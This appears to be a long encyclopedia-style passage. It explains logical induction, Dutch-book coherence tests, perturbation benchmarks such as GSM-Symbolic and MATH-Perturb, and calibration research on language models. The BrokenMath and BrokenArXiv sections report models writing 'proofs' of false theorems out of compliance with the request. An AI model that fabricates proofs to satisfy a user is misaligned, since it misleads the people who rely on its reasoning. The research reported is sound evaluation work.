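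The day's prices and trades depend on each other. If a trader buys the sentence "This sentence costs less than 50 cents today" whenever it costs less than 50 cents and sells it otherwise, no price stops the trading. The definition avoids this by requiring trades to vary continuously with prices, so between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, a logical inductor's prices approach 50 cents.

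### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing a program that computes one. On day n, the program does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders. To produce the list, it pairs every possible program with every possible time limit of the right kind, and ignores any program that overruns.
2. It makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b, and scales down any trade that could lose the copy more than b dollars in total.
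3. It combines the copies into one large trader, in which the kth trader with budget b has weight 2<sup>−k−b</sup>. The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the large trader can never lose more than that. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the large trader would too, because it includes a fixed fraction of that trader's trades.
4. It searches for prices at which the large trader gains at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true.

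There are always prices at which the large trader cannot profit. The proof considers a rule that raises the price of each sentence the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of each one it wants to sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the trades vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. The program finds a close enough approximation by trying one list of prices after another.

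The large trader gains at most $1 over all days (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), so neither it nor any efficient trader exploits the market.

### What the criterion guarantees

The simplest guarantee is that the price of each sentence converges to a limit. If the price of Goldbach's conjecture kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Every theorem has a limiting price of 1 and every refutable sentence has a limiting price of 0. If two sentences contradict each other, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. Getting the theorems right in the limit is easy, since a program could price every sentence at 0 and raise the price to 1 when it finds a proof.

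Getting prices right before the proofs arrive is harder. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems, one for each day, a logical inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. For example, the nth claim could be that the number written as a 1 followed by 10<sup>n</sup> zeros is the sum of two primes. These claims are short, but searching for the primes soon becomes hopeless. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, a finite calculation would prove each claim, so a logical inductor eventually prices each day's claim close to $1. If the price fell below 95 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could profit without limit by repeatedly buying on such a day and waiting for the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

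Some sequences have no pattern that an efficient program can find. If certain far-off digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, the price of "this digit is a 7" on the day each claim comes up approaches 10 cents over successive claims, and each claim's price later moves to $0 or $1. For claims that n-digit numbers are prime, the price on day n would approach $1 for primes and $0 for other numbers, because fast primality tests exist and some trader uses one.

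The calibration guarantee applies only in the long run. It covers a sequence of claims, one for each day, that the axioms either prove or disprove. Suppose that on infinitely many days, the day's claim is priced between 75 and 85 cents. If the share of true claims among those days' claims converges, its limit is between 75% and 85%. (The exact theorem gives less weight to prices near the edges of the range.) If the share never converges, it still returns to that range, or arbitrarily close to it, infinitely often.

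Even for a sensible forecaster, the share of claims that turn out true may never settle. Suppose the claims come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and an unpredictable digit of π makes each group entirely true or entirely false. A confidence of 50% is right for each new group, but the latest group always contains about 90% of the claims so far. The share of true claims at the end of each group is therefore either at least about 90% or at most about 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result, that the average error shrinks to zero when there is time to compute the earlier answers before the next forecast. None of this determines how well calibrated the prices are over any particular thousand questions, which is what researchers measure in language models.

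### Claims that the axioms leave undecided

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. To see why it can't be 0, imagine a trader with $1 who spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price approached 0, the trader would buy infinitely many shares for at most $1. Because the axioms never refute the sentence, there would always be an assignment of truth values, consistent with the theorems published so far, that makes each share worth $1, so the trader would exploit the market. A similar trader who sells shares shows that the limit can't be 1.

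The consistency of Peano arithmetic is such a sentence, assuming the axioms are in fact consistent. A logical inductor that learns from the theorems of Peano arithmetic becomes confident about finite versions of it. On day n, it assigns a probability near 1 to "no proof of a contradiction has fewer than f(n) symbols", for any computable function f, however fast it grows. But the probability of the general statement stays below 1, because none of the theorems it learns from rule out nonstandard models, in which the general statement can be false. The method therefore doesn't single out the ordinary whole numbers, and a system could satisfy the criterion without its symbols having their intended interpretation.

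In 1964, Haim Gaifman proposed the condition that a reasoner's confidence in a claim of the form "every number has this property" should approach 1 as the reasoner sees more and more instances with no exceptions. Hutter and colleagues adopted this condition in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012). Will Sawin and Abram Demski later proved that no program can even approximate the resulting probabilities. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) attributes this impossibility to Gaifman's condition and shows that interpreting the language over the standard model already implies the condition.

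The conflict follows from Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth. If a coherent reasoner applied Gaifman's condition to general claims of every complexity, it would give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. A formula of arithmetic can describe the limit of any program's successive guesses, so if a program's guesses approached these probabilities, such a formula would define truth, contradicting the theorem.

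In 2012, Demski described a computable method whose probabilities are coherent in the limit. Logical induction adds guarantees about learning patterns in mathematical claims before they are proved.

### How little the guarantees say about any given day

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether it meets the logical induction criterion. For example, a market that meets the criterion, called a logical inductor, would still meet it if someone set every price to 0 on day 23. Therefore, no one can tell from a system's record up to today whether it meets the criterion.

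No program can calculate, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. Such a program could be used to decide which sentences are theorems, which Church's and Turing's results rule out. One would search for a proof of a sentence while watching its price. The search would eventually find a proof of any theorem. The price of any other sentence has a limit below $1, so it would eventually be outside some margin after the day calculated for that margin.

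In *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic argues that a long-run guarantee is encouraging only if methods that have it also tend to do well in a reasonable time. This is a fair objection to treating logical induction as a design for a machine, but Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend it for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal method that no computer can run. Their algorithm can run in principle, but it has to test each list of prices against every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences traded. With only 100 sentences, there can be about 10<sup>30</sup> assignments. The algorithm also cannot focus on a question the user cares about, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

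A trained network with fixed weights that gives a sentence the same price every day cannot be a logical inductor. Its limiting prices would be its current prices, so they would have to equal 1 for theorems and be less than 1 for all other sentences. Running the network would then decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do. This argument does not apply to a system that keeps learning or calculates for longer each day, but no known theorem shows that any trained system meets the logical induction criterion.

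### Betting against trained models

Researchers can still test real systems against weaker bettors. *A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning* proposes calling a system reliable if a sceptic with limited information cannot exploit its forecasts. On this view, a system is reliable only relative to a class of tests.

This standard is more demanding when the bettors can work out more. Suppose a system is certain that 91 is prime and not composite. A bettor who only checks whether those two answers conflict can't exploit the system, but one who can divide by 7 can make money immediately by betting that 91 is composite. If a problem is still open, nobody can yet collect on a bet about the answer itself.

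Tests for contradictions need no answer key. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 language models for the probabilities of various stock returns and computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. One model gave two non-overlapping ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167. Buying a third of a share in each range and selling a third of a share in the combined range guarantees a profit of about 0.011 for each unit staked.

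The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately, although accuracy differed much less between models. Irrelevant details in the question could increase incoherence tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherence does not guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is perfectly coherent. Their results concern shares, but the same method would work for mathematical claims whose logical relations are known.

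Training on text can produce incoherence. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, considers a collection of texts in which half the writers assert a claim and half deny it. Suppose those who assert it wrote 60% of the formal texts and 40% of the casual ones. A model that predicts the texts perfectly gives the claim a probability of 60% when the question is formal and 40% when it is casual. A bettor can sell the model a share in the claim at 60 cents, buy one at 40, and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. More text of the same kind would not help, because the model already predicts the text correctly.

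Some differences between a model's answers are acceptable. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends testing coherence within a single assigned role, such as a weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether a model's answers in different roles should agree. Users can more reasonably expect the same answer when they only reword a question.

Dragonevskiy also trained small models, with up to 7 billion parameters, to resist such bets. The first version of the training reduced the profit from bets on a claim and its negation about a hundredfold, but in half the runs the model ended up giving uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewarded calibration solved this without reducing accuracy. However, the largest model was almost perfectly coherent but also almost totally confident on most questions, and the training did not reduce factual errors.

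## Experiments that vary the problem and watch the answer

A bettor can profit from an AI system's contradictions without knowing the right answers, but researchers who know the answers can learn more. They take a problem that a model solves, change it slightly and see whether the model still solves it. If a trivial change leads to a wrong answer, the original answer could easily have been wrong too, so it was not what philosophers call a safe belief.

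### How the tests work

Researchers call these experiments perturbation tests. Some changes should not affect the answer, such as renaming a character, writing "5 dollars" in place of "$5", or adding an irrelevant fact. Others, such as new numbers, change the correct answer in a way the researchers can calculate. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) varies only the presentation of a problem, because new numbers would also change the mathematics. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses seven types of change, each at five levels of severity. In one type, each level adds more on-topic but unnecessary text.

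Here is an invented example. A model answers 200 word problems, and then a second version of each with different numbers:

| | Second version right | Second version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 160 | 20 |
| Original wrong | 8 | 12 |

The model solved 180 originals (90%) and 168 second versions (84%), so its accuracy fell by 6 points. Of the 180 problems it solved at first, it failed 20 (11%) after the change. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) calls each of these failures a flip. The 6-point drop understates how fragile the model's answers were, because the model also solved the second versions of eight problems it had failed at first, which partly offset the flips.

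Only the 28 problems with differing results help show whether the change did harm. If it did no harm, each of those results would be equally likely to get better or worse, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would happen about 4% of the time. The invented result is therefore fairly good but not overwhelming evidence of harm.

Some answers would also flip if the researchers repeated the original question, because models usually sample their words at random. *Fragile Reasoning* removes this noise by making each model always choose its most probable next token. A single altered version is also a weak test of whether a model can reliably solve any one problem, because a model that fails one variant in ten will usually pass the one it gets.

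### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind starts from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only the four basic operations. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models on them.

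Scores varied from set to set, although every set needed the same reasoning. The gap between the best and worst set was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, both small open models. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 problems was on the high side of the model's scores on the variants. On average, changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, which had little effect.

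Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems longer. In one problem, a 60-minute call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. A longer version lowers the price again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and takes 25% off any bill above $10, which reduces the total to $18. Accuracy fell as the researchers added such clauses.

Adding irrelevant facts to problems caused the largest drops in accuracy. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The worst-affected model's accuracy on problems like this fell by more than 65%, and showing a model eight worked versions of the same question generally did not help. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised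 that language models reproduce steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

### Objections to the statistics and the conclusion

Chance alone could produce much of the variation between sets. Suppose a model had an 85% chance of solving each problem. Its score on 100 problems would have a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 16 points. The spread would be smaller if some problems were much harder than others. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, uses GSM-Symbolic as its case study to show why such claims need better statistics.

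The finding that 21 models did better on the original problems than on the variants is harder to dismiss. But the models all answered the same 100 originals, so their results are not 21 independent pieces of evidence. If the originals happened to be slightly easier than the variants, every model would tend to do worse on the variants.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found such a difference in the variants, which contained larger numbers than the originals although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep the numbers similar. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the open models with a method that treats variants of one problem as related, and only eight showed a statistically significant change. Larger numbers accounted for half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect also lost significance under all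 four alternative prompts.

This weakens the original conclusion but doesn't establish the opposite one. With only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points can easily miss statistical significance. And if larger numbers explain the errors, the models still have a weakness, though a different one from the one Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed.

Some of the supposedly irrelevant facts may have been relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on LessWrong, describes a rerun with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where Mirzadeh and colleagues worked, had not released the problems with irrelevant facts, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones for the rerun. The large drops in accuracy reappeared on the full set. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the added facts and judged only 117 to be irrelevant. One rejected fact was that three of a basketball player's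 baskets were two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the total. On the 117 remaining problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no drop.

The rerun is good evidence that newer models do not automatically calculate with every number they are given. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4o's original failures, because the questions were different. A second AI auditor kept 36% of the facts, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, so the line between irrelevant and ambiguous is uncertain, though the accuracy drops disappeared with either auditor. Strict filtering may also remove the facts most likely to mislead a careless solver. Some of the original errors are hard to excuse, such as leaving small kiwis out of a count of kiwis.

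### Changes that defeat the old method

Changing the numbers in a problem usually leaves the solution method intact. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models detect when a familiar method no longer works. Mathematically trained PhD students wrote two new versions of each of 279 hard competition problems. The simple version needs the same method as the original, while the hard version looks almost the same but needs a different method.

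| Model | Originals | Simple changes | Hard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and three of them, chosen at random, give talks. What is the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 consecutive trios, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the talks have an order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit together, and the one in the middle must speak second. If they sit together, the probability of this is 1/3, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the hard version wrong in half of 20 attempts, sometimes by treating the new condition as equivalent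 to the old one and answering 1/12.

The drop reflects the greater difficulty of the hard versions as well as misapplied methods. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% to memorised techniques or assumptions. The sample is small and the judgement partly subjective, but the result suggests that much of the drop comes from ordinary difficulty.

In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) found large drops in accuracy from much milder changes. They collected 522 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates and wrote programs to vary 100 of them. For 63 of these, the programs changed only the variable names and phrasing, and the answer stayed the same. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.9% on the originals and 19.6 percentage points lower on the variations. All 18 other models also did worse on the variations. Renaming a variable doesn't make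 a problem harder, so memorised solutions are a more plausible explanation here than in MATH-Perturb.

### How newer models score

MATH-Perturb and Putnam-AXIOM tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so their figures are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Later results on school problems show much smaller effects. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model for its time, answered 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems with written reasoning. Its accuracy was 1.3 points lower than on the original problems, and 1.8% of the problems flipped.

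The best recent evidence on harder mathematics comes from new problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on competitions soon after they are held. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on each of two high-school contests from February 2026 and 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where models must write proofs. On the 2025 Olympiad, the best model available beforehand had scored just under 5%. FrontierMath is a largely unpublished set of research-level problems. Later in 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on its hardest tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. An earlier Claude model had scored below 10% on that tier at the start of the year.

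Nobody could get such scores by reciting old solutions. But these tests do not pair each problem with a slightly altered version, so they do not measure how often a small change would have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

### Asking for a proof of something false

In all these tests, the question has a correct answer, but a user may also ask for a proof of a false claim. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tests how models respond to such requests. A language model turned problems from 2025 competitions into plausible but false theorems, and a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked and refined them. One original problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon with given corners. The altered version asks for a proof that the difference is 40, which is false.

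The final set had 504 false theorems. Another language model classified each response by whether it tried to prove the theorem, and these classifications matched human labels 95% of the time.

| Model | False theorems "proved" | Original problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5% | 48.2% |
| Grok 4 | 43.4% | 46.8% |
| o4-mini | 46.6% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 48.4% |

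Models were generally more likely to accept false versions of problems they could not solve. On the theorems that came from proof problems, GPT-5 "proved" 21.5% of the false versions when it could prove the original and 47.7% when it could not. This is a concern for anyone who wants help with an open problem, since the model probably cannot solve it either.

The newest comparable figures come from MathArena's BrokenArXiv test, which uses 87 false statements adapted from research papers of early 2026. Higher scores are better, and GPT-5.5 got 71.7%, GPT-5.4 got 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 got 4.5%. Because the judge can give half marks, these scores don't show exactly what share of the false statements each model "proved", but they imply at most about 28% for GPT-5.5 and between 91% and 96% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models predate the leading models of late 2026.

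A model may claim to prove a statement without holding a stable belief that it is true, since a request for a proof presupposes that one exists. When Petrov and colleagues told models to check the statement before proving it, the rate at which DeepSeek-V3.1 claimed to prove false statements fell by 34.1 percentage points. Many of its "proofs" therefore reflected compliance more than a settled view. Asking models how confident they were helped much less. Choosing the least confident of 16 responses reduced one model's rate by 6.4 points, and the other selections made little difference or did harm.

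Even so, accepting a claim because a model offers a proof is unreliable. Suppose a model offers proofs of 90% of true statements (an invented figure) and 29% of false ones. If half the statements users bring are true, about 76% of the claims it "proves" are true. If only one in ten is true, as might happen with speculative conjectures, about 26% of the claims it "proves" are true.

A model could get a perfect score on BrokenMath by refusing to prove anything. *Euston* (2026) therefore uses 200 true and 200 false statements, so a model that always refuses scores 50%. A related test, SOOHAK, has 340 sound problems and 99 with contradictions or missing assumptions. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* reports that every model identified the flaw in fewer than half of the 99. Larger models and models that reasoned longer solved more of the sound problems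 but were not reliably better at spotting the flawed ones.

### Consistency tests without an answer key

All of these tests need someone to know the truth. Consistency tests don't, because they compare a model's answers only with each other.

The simplest experiment asks a model to judge both a claim and its negation. Suppose, in another invented example, that a model judges 1,000 claims and their negations, and in 60 cases it calls both true or both false. Exactly one answer is wrong in each of those cases, so at least 60 of its 2,000 answers, or 3%, are wrong. In each of the other 940 pairs, both answers could be right or both could be wrong, so the test establishes only a minimum error rate.

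*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which tests reasoning with probability words, asks each question in a positive and a negative form. A leading question such as "Is it not correct that 97 is prime?" can make a model that tends to agree seem to contradict itself about primes. "Is it true that...?" and "Is it false that...?" are more neutral.

Another test compares equivalent forms of a claim, such as "97 is prime" and "97 has exactly two divisors". Logical equivalence is too broad a standard for this test. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that any two provable statements are trivially equivalent, because each can be proved separately. "97 is prime" is therefore equivalent to any proven theorem, however difficult, and a sensible reasoner could be sure of one and unsure of the other. Li and colleagues count two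 statements as equivalent only if a chain of permitted steps turns each into the other. Without such a restriction, a language model "proved" both directions for about two in five pairs that were not equivalent in this sense, under two of the four prompts they tried.

Researchers can also compare a general claim with its special cases. Suppose a model asserts that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The formula gives primes from n = 0 to n = 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681. If the model correctly factors this as 41 × 41, it has contradicted its general claim. A general claim implies each of its cases, so a model should never be more confident in Goldbach's conjecture than in the claim that a particular even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

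A method that is nearly always right can contradict itself only rarely, so consistency is necessary for reliability, but it isn't sufficient. The appearance rule for primes calls 91 prime under every wording, although 91 is 7 × 13. Kripke's quus passes the most obvious test of addition because it gives the same result when the two numbers are swapped. It fails when the numbers are regrouped, since (40 quus 40) quus 1 is 5 but 40 quus (40 quus 1) is 81. A system that answers 0 to every sum passes both tests. Testing more relations rules out more wrong functions, but someone still has to supply a fact that separates the intended function from the others that satisfy every relation tested.

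### Longer numbers

Consistency tests and small changes usually stay near the original problem. Tests of length generalisation move steadily away from it by checking whether a model can apply a method it knows to longer inputs.

Addition is hard to do without written working, because a carry can travel the whole length of the sum. For example, 4,444,444 + 5,555,555 is 9,999,999, but adding 1 to the first number makes the total 10,000,000 and changes every digit. A model that writes the answer from left to right has to work out all the carries before it writes the first digit. With written working, it can add column by column from the right. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that such intermediate steps can overcome some limits of the transformer, the design behind most language models, though a great many steps may be needed.

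Notes do not prevent slips, as Barman and colleagues found with long column-by-column sums. Multiplication should get worse faster, because the school method needs n² single-digit products for two n-digit numbers. Suppose each elementary step has an independent 0.1% chance of error, and ignore the additions that follow the products:

| Digits in each number | Expected accuracy, addition | Expected accuracy, multiplication |
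|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 67.0% |
| 35 | 96.6% | 29.4% |

These are calculations, not measurements. As with addition, a steep fall in accuracy could come from ordinary slips alone.

Having a program do the arithmetic might not be enough. Długosz and colleagues cite a study by Shrestha and colleagues in which large numbers in word problems often disrupted the reasoning as well as the arithmetic. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was no more robust when it ran code than when it reasoned in writing. The problems used small numbers, so arithmetic was probably not what limited the model.

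### Contamination and untested cases

A perturbation test relies on the altered problem being new to the model. Contamination occurs when test problems or their solutions are in the training data. ICLR Blogposts notes that its extent is hard to establish, partly because many developers disclose little about their data.

Huang and colleagues took 279 problems from both halves of a public collection, one meant for training and one for testing. MetaMath-13B, an older open model, solved 32% of the originals from the training half and 5% of those from the test half. After simple changes to the problems, it solved 7% and 8%, so most of its apparent ability on the training half disappeared. The stronger o1-mini solved 94% and 95% of the originals, so it showed no comparable sign of having memorised one half.

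Variants can become contaminated too. Apple published the main GSM-Symbolic problems in 2024, so a model trained later may have seen them, and a small drop in accuracy in 2026 is less impressive than when the problems were new. MathArena therefore releases new versions of its research tests every month, and it does not let models search the web during them.

Fresh variants still test only the changes that somebody thought to make. Variants of the same template are also not independent tests. If a model gets either all variants of a template right or all of them wrong, 5,000 correct answers across 100 templates count as only 100 observations. By the rule of three, they put the error rate below about 3%, whereas 5,000 independent correct answers would put it below about 0.06%. A model could pass every variant and still fail on a kind of problem that none of the templates covers, or on a rare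 combination of numbers that a template's 50 variants missed.

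## Experiments on whether confidence tracks correctness

Nobody can test every variant of a problem, but a model's confidence might show which answers need checking. If a model gave 99% confidence to the sums it got right and 60% to the ones it got wrong, a user could check the doubtful sums by hand and accept the rest.

### Three ways to measure confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a percentage along with its answer. This works with any model, but the percentage is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached the answer.

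Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use another language model to shorten each response, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The confidence is the share of responses that give the most common answer. If 14 of 20 responses give 124 for 48 + 76, the confidence is 70%. Answers can differ even when the model is not in doubt, because some questions have many correct answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give an example they credit to Owain Evans: a request for a composite number between 1 and 100 has 74 correct answers.

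A probe estimates a model's confidence from its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network produces as the model processes a question. Researchers record the activations for many questions and train the probe, a simple classifier, to predict from them whether the model answered correctly. The classifier is usually linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

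### Calibration error

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and another 100 at 50% confidence, and 70 answers in each set are right. Its confidence is 20 percentage points too high on the first set and 20 points too low on the second. Over all 200 answers, its average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so comparing only these averages makes the model look perfectly calibrated.

Expected calibration error prevents gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the size of the gap in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups:

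calibration error = Σ (n<sub>k</sub> / n) × |accuracy<sub>k</sub> − confidence<sub>k</sub>|

Here n<sub>k</sub> is the number of answers in group k and n is the total. The example gives ½ × 20 + ½ × 20 = 20 points. Some researchers square the gaps before averaging and then take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight.

A perfectly calibrated model can still be no help in deciding which answers to check. If it gives every answer 70% confidence and 70% are right, it has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of how well confidence distinguishes them is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

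*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a simulation of 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, in which confidence is almost perfectly calibrated but overlaps between right and wrong answers. With the distributions used, reducing the wrong answers from 25% to 5% of the total would mean withholding about 54% of the right ones.

### The first large study

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the letters. Calibration improved with model size but became much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

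For open questions, including sums and school word problems, the researchers had the model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true or false. They took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. Without examples, this confidence was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 worked examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than the rest.

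"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (2022) tested models trained to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. Their calibration did not carry over reliably from one kind of question to another. When a model was trained for this only on trivia, its predictions separated the arithmetic questions it got right from those it got wrong with an AUROC of 0.93, but the probabilities it gave were often far from how often it was right. On the word problems of GSM8K, the AUROC was only 0.62. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training raised the GSM8K figure to 0.75, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

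### How training and reasoning change calibration

Training models to predict text tends to make them calibrated, and Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some questions but only 60% accurate. It could reduce its training loss by slightly lowering the probability of its top answers to those questions, and training should make such an easy improvement. But this requires the model to predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. A model that answers immediately can plausibly do this, but one that reasons in writing first may not be able to predict where its reasoning will lead.

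Their experiments fit this account, although they have fully proved only one of its three steps. On four sets of questions, including GSM8K, models trained only to predict text were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably so when they reasoned first. Models trained further to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated with any style of answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints a similar result for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but not afterwards.

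Reinforcement learning doesn't always increase calibration error. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports these results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 36.3% | 48.1 points | 35.1 points |
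| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 5.0% | 71.0 points | 73.1 points |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 4.4% | 64.5 points | 58.2 points |
| AMC 2023 | 8.9% | 13.3% | 63.5 points | 59.3 points |
| AMC 2024 | 7.8% | 11.5% | 67.0 points | 49.2 points |

The calibration error fell on four of the five tests, but mostly because the model got more answers right. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On MATH, that sum is about 70% before training and 71% after. The implied confidence changed by more than four points only on AMC 2024.

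Qwen 2.5 7B, another small model, also stayed highly confident when its accuracy fell. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports that further training on human preferences lowered the model's GSM8K accuracy from 53.7% to 46.8% and raised its calibration error from 42.9 to 51.2 points. If that error is all overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 97% before the training and 98% after.

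Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards only correct answers, so it doesn't correct the model's confidence. RLCR also asks the model for a confidence c and subtracts a penalty from the reward, which is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected penalty is smallest when c = q. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds a measure of confidence in the reasoning and reports better calibration without much loss of accuracy.

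These methods have not solved the problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence often clusters on a few values even after such training. Adding an earlier training stage raised the rank correlation between one model's confidence and its accuracy across mathematical tests from 0.62 to 0.98. The model's confidence then tended to be higher on the tests where it was more accurate, which is easier to achieve than picking out its wrong answers within a test.

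### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known calibration figures for leading models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions in mathematics and many other subjects. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* explains that each model states a confidence with its answer, and that the calibration error is the version with squared gaps. When the test first came out, the models scored below 10% and had calibration errors above 80 points. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives these figures from February 2026:

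| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 points |

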